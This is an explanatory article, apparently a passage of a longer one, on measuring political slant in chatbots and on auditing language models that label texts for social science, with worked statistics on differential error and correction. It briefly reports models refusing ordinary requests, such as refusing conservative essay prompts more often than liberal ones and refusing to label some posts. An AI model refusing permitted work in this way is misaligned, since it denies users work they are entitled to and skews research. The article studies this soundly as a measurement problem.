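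The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair that Claude failed, in which one response said only that the issue was complex. Their grades differed most for Llama 4, so that model's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

Paired requests don't show which side a chatbot takes when the user hasn't assigned it one. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties and still oppose the death penalty whenever a user asked for its view. High scores on Anthropic's test would therefore be compatible with the Post's results even if the Post had not used newer models.

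### Why facts, refusals and framing need separate scores

Suppose a test has 50 pairs of essay requests, each with one conservative and one liberal request, and a model refuses 20 of the conservative ones but none of the liberal ones. It writes the other 80 essays equally well. If the testers drop every pair with a refusal, the remaining 30 pairs are all balanced and the model scores 100%. If they count those pairs as failures, it scores 60%. The overall refusal rate is 20%, but testers can see that every refusal was on the same side only if they calculate separate rates, which are 40% for conservative requests and 0% for liberal ones.

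Acknowledging the other side's view is also different from treating both sides equally. In Anthropic's results, Llama 4 and Grok 4 mentioned opposing views about equally often, in 31% and 34% of responses, but their even-handedness scores differed by 30 points.

Questions of fact need a score for accuracy, because a test that rewards chatbots for giving "both sides" on whether tariffs raise prices rewards false balance. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for military conquest, saying it could strengthen the US economy. The scoring counts that answer as more balanced than a plain "no".

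### Tracing a slant to its source

Removing the Post's writing instructions, including the word limit, cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers from 80% to 34% without any change to its training. Because instructions alone can change the share this much, it is weak evidence about the training corpus. The surplus of left-leaning text in open corpora could contribute to a slant, but so could rewards for truthful answers, raters' preferences or a hidden system prompt. Röttger and colleagues note that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to encourage fairness and kindness, not because Democrats support it. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

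The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their output. It also suggests that deliberate intervention may explain Grok's exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matches Musk's. Both explanations are plausible, but testing them would require access to Grok's training data and instructions.

Comparing base and chat models helps show which stage of training produces the lean. Rozado found that base models leaned left only mildly on three of the measures and scored near the centre on the quizzes. Pretraining may create a small lean that post-training enlarges. It may also create a larger lean that the tests partly missed because base models often gave incoherent answers, a problem that also arose in the tests of national bias.

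### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Whether a model meets that description depends on the test. GPT-5.5, for example, would look heavily slanted by the Post's method but fairly balanced by the critic's count of one-sided answers.

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality is unattainable and not always desirable, and proposes ways to approximate it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* offers an approximation that officials could measure. They would ask people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly, then choose the answer whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest. If 90% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 65% and 60% approve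 of another, the second wins because its lowest rate is 60% rather than 40%. This lets the public decide instead of a developer or a newspaper, but people on both sides could still approve of an answer that is factually wrong.

A supplier might pass such a test without changing how it trained the model. In the study Harrison describes, telling models to be neutral reduced the slant readers saw in the answers. A government that tested only the answers would not learn whether the training text was balanced.

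## Checking a model that codes texts for a study

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label thousands of texts, then use the labels to compare groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. It uses 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled texts that humans had already coded, using five to seven prompts per task.

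The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human codes and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a statistically significant difference that the human codes did not, failed to produce one that the human codes did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

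| Source of labels | Differences invented | Real differences missed | Real differences reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels produced false differences three times as often as random labels did. Random mistakes affect both groups alike, so they mostly hide real differences. GPT-4o's mistakes must therefore often have been more common in one group than in the other.

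A researcher who chooses the model and prompt after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Even with only the seven best models, 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference could show a significant one.

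Adding examples or more detail to the prompt did little to prevent errors. These changes accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers could explain, although rewording a prompt could still flip an individual result. Even labels that closely matched the human codes could lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, labels that scored 0.96 out of 1 for agreement did so 16% of the time.

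Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as a wrong conclusion in the study, even though the two estimates may hardly differ. False positives approached 70% near the usual threshold of 0.05, but errors were also common far from it.

Newer models have the same problem. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and prompt, some using versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on labeling tweets by US legislators as civil or uncivil. Republicans were less uncivil than Democrats according to the human codes, but more uncivil according to all ten sets of model labels. The difference was significant in eight of those ten sets.

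### When errors differ between groups

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether group A's posts are more hostile than group B's. A model labels 1,000 posts from each group and calls 40% of A's and 30% of B's hostile. The standard error of the 10-point gap is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) = 2.1 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, so the finding looks secure. The researcher then draws another 200 posts from each group at random and has people code them without seeing the model's labels.

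| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model says hostile, people say not | 12% | 5% |
| People say hostile, model says not | 3% | 4% |
| Model and people agree | 85% | 91% |

These are percentages of all 200 posts in each group. The model agrees with people 88% of the time overall, but it overcounts hostility by 9 points in group A and by 1 point in group B. This is differential error, a labelling error whose rate differs between the groups or periods being compared. If the model had overcounted by 9 points in both groups, both shares would be wrong but the difference between them would be right.

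*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows that errors can cancel out in the total and still distort a comparison. If a model overcounted one group by 4 points and undercounted another by 4, the gap between them would be wrong by 8.

A single accuracy figure can't show whether a study's results are reliable. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate, and the study's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about labels that are 95% accurate.

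### Correcting the gap

The hand-coded posts can correct the result as well as reveal the problem. For any set of posts,

true share = average model label + average of (human code − model label)

Hostile posts count as 1 and others as 0. The 1,000 posts give a precise estimate of the average model label, and the 200 hand-coded posts give an estimate of the average difference, hand label minus model label. That difference is −1 for a false positive and +1 for a false negative.

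Group A: 40% + (3% − 12%) = 31%

Group B: 30% + (4% − 5%) = 29%

The gap falls from 10 points to 2. Because the two samples are separate, their variances add:

variance = variance of model labels / 1,000 + variance of (human − model) / 200

The variance of the difference is the total error rate minus the square of the average difference. For A that is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, and for B it is 0.09 − 0.01² = 0.090. The corrected gap therefore has a standard error of

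√(0.24 / 1,000 + 0.142 / 200 + 0.21 / 1,000 + 0.090 / 200) = 4.0 points

The new interval runs from about −6 to 10 points, so the study doesn't show which group is more hostile. It does give fairly good evidence of differential error, because the correction lowered the gap by 8 points, with a standard error of 3.4 for that change.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for averages, regressions and other statistics. Its confidence intervals are valid whatever mistakes the model makes, but they are narrow only if the model makes few.

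In the made-up study, the 400 hand-coded posts alone would give a standard error of 4.6 points. Adding the model's 2,000 labels cuts it to 4.0, about the same gain as hand-coding 60 more posts per group. Having the model label 100,000 posts per group instead of 1,000 would cut it only to 3.4, because the uncertainty about the model's errors would remain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers formulas and software for calculating how many hand-coded posts a study needs. The made-up study would need about 280 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point gap.

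A poor model can make the result less precise than hand codes alone. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera simulated a researcher who had hand-coded a tenth of the legislators' tweets. The hand codes alone gave an interval 0.25 wide for the party gap. Adding corrected labels from the best chat model widened it to 0.30, and adding the worst model's widened it to 0.46. The correction still brought every estimate close to the human result.

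*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the model:

estimate = average human code + λ × (average model label in the large sample − average model label in the hand-coded sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the correction above, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's codes. If, for both A and B, the model labeled the same share of posts hostile in the hand-coded set as in the rest, the best values of λ would be about 0.54 for A and 0.65 for B. The gap would still be 2 points, but its standard error would fall to 3.4.

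### Using corrected labels in a regression

A researcher may also want to compare the groups while allowing for topic or year. Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, gives each post a corrected label that can go into an ordinary regression:

corrected label = model label + (human code − model label) / π

Here π is the probability that the researcher selected the post for hand coding. Posts without a human code keep the model's label. Suppose the researcher treats all 1,200 of A's posts as one collection and hand-codes a random 200, so that π is 1/6. A false positive then gets a corrected label of 1 + 6 × (0 − 1) = −5, and a false negative gets 6. These values make no sense for a single post, but each hand-coded mistake has to stand for about five others that nobody checked. If the model calls 480 of the 1,200 posts hostile and the hand-coded posts include 24 false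 positives and 6 false negatives, the average is

(480 − 6 × 24 + 6 × 6) / 1,200 = 31%

In the full method, a second program predicts the human code from the model's label and other facts about the post, and the formula uses that prediction instead of the raw label. The program makes each prediction without using that post's human code.

Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false positives down to or near the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Their lowest average risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human codes and no model labels. The model is most useful when it makes few errors and people can code only a small fraction of the texts.

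### Which posts to hand-code, and who codes them

The correction assumes that the model's errors on the hand-coded posts are typical of its errors on the rest. A researcher who picked short, clear posts might find only half as many errors. The corrected shares would then be 35.5% and 29.5%, leaving a gap of 6 points instead of 2. Picking the newest or most ambiguous posts would also make the correction unreliable.

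Posts can have different chances of being randomly selected, as long as every post has some chance and the calculation uses the right selection probability, π, for each. For example, the researcher could hand-code a random one in three of the posts that mention politics and one in twelve of the others.

The prompt should also be final before anyone compares the model's labels with these human codes. If the researcher rewrites the prompt until the model does well on the 400 posts, its error rate will be lower on those posts than on others.

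Neither method can correct errors by the human coders, because both treat human codes as the truth. If the coders wrongly called another 8% of A's posts hostile, and the model had called those posts hostile too, the corrected share for A would be 39%. The gap would again be 10 points, but now after a correction that appears valid.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research by Sap and colleagues, who found that people with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Coders who learned the likely dialect of a tweet became less likely to call it offensive, so hiding the writer's background doesn't always make coding fairer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) adds that when people judge how another group would see a text, they may imagine unrepresentative members of that group and also misjudge how those members would react.

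One safeguard is to have coders from both groups code the same posts, then calculate the corrected gap separately from each group's codes. If the results differ, the groups disagree about what counts as hostile, and more coding won't settle it. A model may also agree with some coders more than others. In one dataset in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. However, none of the paper's 21 tests for such differences remained significant after allowing for the number of tests.

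### Before the model labels the posts

Most of an audit happens before the correction. The researcher should first state the population and period, such as public posts by adults in groups A and B from 2019 to 2025. This determines which posts belong in the random sample and how far the result applies.

The next step is to check whether the model can read those posts. A small pilot should sample posts from each language, dialect and year, including some that a reader can understand only by recognising slang, names or events. Posts written after the model's effective cutoff need particular attention, because that cutoff can be years earlier than the reported one. If the posts are in two languages, the pilot should also test the instructions in both, because the language of a prompt can change a model's answers.

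The researcher then keeps to one model version and records the full prompt, the settings and the date of use. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that model names ending in "latest" can point to a new version without notice. They recommend open-weight models, which researchers can save and run again.

Labeling the same texts several times shows how much the labels vary by chance, but consistent labels can still be wrong. In one of Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's tasks, Gemma 4's scores were poor but very stable, between 0.512 and 0.514 out of 1 in three runs.

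### Matched texts

If a model finds more hostility in group A's posts, it may be reacting to how that group's members write. To test this, a researcher can give the model pairs of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect, or in a name that suggests a group.

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method from experiments in which listeners judge speakers of two languages or dialects. They gave models tweets in African American Language and versions in mainstream English, using prompts that never mentioned race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They compared the probabilities each model assigned to adjectives describing the writer.

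GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". When the prompt named African Americans instead, its top adjectives included "passionate" and "intelligent". Asking a model about a group therefore can't replace testing it on the group's writing.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label 20 short messages, each with matched versions in two varieties of English. All 19 labelled the African American Language versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and 18 labelled them toxic more often, by an average of 9. The difference in anger was statistically significant for nine of the models.

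Törnberg wrote the dialect versions from a list of grammatical features, and real posts may contain fewer of them. Hofmann and colleagues found that a higher density of these features produced stronger stereotypes, so the effect on ordinary posts could be smaller.

Changing only a name had much weaker effects. Black names raised "aggressive" labels by about 1 point and made people seem 3 points more employable, whereas writing in the dialect made them seem about 30 points less employable. An auditor who swapped only names could have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants.

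In the made-up study, people who know how both groups write could rewrite 100 posts in the other group's style, and others could check that the meaning hasn't changed. Suppose the model calls 12 posts hostile only in A's style and 3 only in B's. If style made no difference, each of those 15 posts would be equally likely to be called hostile in A's style or in B's, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time.

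As a quick further check, the researcher can add posts that nobody would call hostile, such as bus timetables. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) used this idea to test simulated respondents in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*. Seven of nine models gave simulated men and women significantly different opinions about how harmful a claim was, even when the claim was harmless, such as that a circle is round.

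A model can pass the matched test and still make more errors on A's real posts, perhaps because A writes more about violent crime. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also used texts with unmatched meanings. The researcher still needs hand-coded posts to measure the total error.

A model that is biased on one task isn't necessarily biased on others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared labels from three models with labels from people in different groups on four tasks. It found no consistent bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task mattered more. Both this finding and Törnberg's can be true, because this study examined whose judgements the models matched, while Törnberg examined how models judged different writers.

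### Errors by group and year

Once people have coded the random sample, the researcher should calculate false positives and false negatives separately for each group and period. A model could, for example, misclassify new slang as hostile. If its false positives rose from 5% of posts in 2019 to 12% in 2025, the measured share of hostile posts would rise by 7 points even if the actual share had not changed.

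Timoneda and Vallejo Vera found that models distorted trends in a set of articles that people had coded for whether they conveyed a political threat. Mistral and Llama exaggerated how much the share of articles conveying a threat had changed over time, while one version of GPT-5.5-mini understated it.

Small samples limit this step. Two hundred posts over seven years leave fewer than 30 per year, so it would be better to compare two longer periods or code more posts. Törnberg doubts that the usual small validation samples would reveal the biases in the matched-text tests. In the made-up study, 200 posts per group were enough to detect an 8-point difference in error, but a 3-point difference would have been smaller than its standard error.

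Researchers should count the model's refusals separately, because accuracy scores often leave them out (*Who Gets Counted?*, 2026). If 310 of A's 1,000 posts are hostile and the model refuses to label 100 of those but labels every other post correctly, the measured share of hostile posts is 210 out of 900, or 23%, instead of 31%. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that even mentioning which sports team someone supports can change how often GPT-4 refuses. People should code a random selection of the refused posts, or all of them if there are few.

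### Other models, correction and reporting

The researcher should then repeat the analysis with other models and reasonable rewordings of the prompt, all chosen in advance. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) argues that each model has its own pattern of errors, so the choice of model affects which errors enter the study. If the gap ranges from −2 to 12 points across ten combinations of model and prompt, the researcher should report the whole range rather than a single preferred result.

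Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because models often make the same mistakes. For each pair of chat models that labelled the legislators' tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera divided the number of tweets both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 52%, compared with about 13% if the models' errors had been unrelated. The five best chat-model set-ups all mislabelled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total, so a majority vote among them would have mislabelled those tweets too.

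RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had trained on human codes, labelled 182 of those 298 correctly. The party gap calculated from its labels was also nearly right without correction. A researcher with enough hand-coded texts to train such a model should include it in the comparison.

After these checks, the researcher corrects the results. A useful report gives the results before and after the correction, the errors and refusals for each group, how the researcher chose the hand-coded posts, and every model and prompt tried. For the made-up study, the report would state that the model put A's posts 10 points above B's, and that the corrected gap was 2 points with an interval from −6 to 10. A true gap of 8 or 9 points would still be possible, so the study shouldn't claim that the groups are equally hostile.

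A stricter option is to publish the prompt and analysis plan, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards. Nobody could have adjusted the prompt to get a particular result from a model that didn't yet exist.

### Summaries and interviews

Researchers also use models to summarise large collections of text or find themes in interviews. Mistakes are harder to notice in this work than in coding, because when a summary leaves out a view, there is no wrong label to find.

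*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models' summaries represent people with minority views. It used 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life. Participants reported whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Some difference is reasonable, since a short summary can't give a view held by 3% of people as much space as one held by 60%. A researcher therefore needs to decide beforehand whether a rare view should get space in proportion to its support or at least one mention.

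*DOCKET* (2026) compared claims generated by models with those in public comments on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims were based on personal experience. The paper predicts the same imbalance in summaries of public comments, which is plausible, but summarising comments is a different task from writing them.

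The order of the texts can also affect a summary, according to research cited in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026). *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving a speaker out from misreporting what the speaker said. An audit should count these errors separately, because a summary that mentions every group could still get one group's position wrong.

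For interviews, Baumann and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, *Using large language models for qualitative analysis can introduce serious bias*. If the researcher already has a list of themes, each theme is a yes-or-no label for each interview, and the correction for hostile posts also works here. It can't recover a theme missing from the list, so people should read a random selection of interviews and write down their own themes before seeing the model's.

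The researcher can also test the model by planting statements in the texts. Suppose a study has 200 interviews about a new bus service, and none mentions that the stops are unsafe for blind passengers. The researcher writes that complaint in several natural wordings, adds it to five randomly chosen interviews and has the model summarise the whole set. Repeating this 20 times, with different interviews and a different order each time, shows how often the complaint appears in the summary. The researcher should also have the model summarise the original interviews, in case it mentions blind passengers anyway.

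To find out whether the model leaves out a group's views or just rare ones, the researcher can write the same complaint in mainstream English and in a minority dialect, and plant each version in the same number of interviews. If the mainstream version appears in 16 of 20 summaries and the dialect version in 9 of 20, the dialect is the likely reason. If both appear in 9 of 20, the model is probably omitting rare views whoever holds them. Testing several different complaints would make either result more convincing, and planting each in 2, 5 and 20 interviews would show how common a view has to be before the summary reliably includes it.
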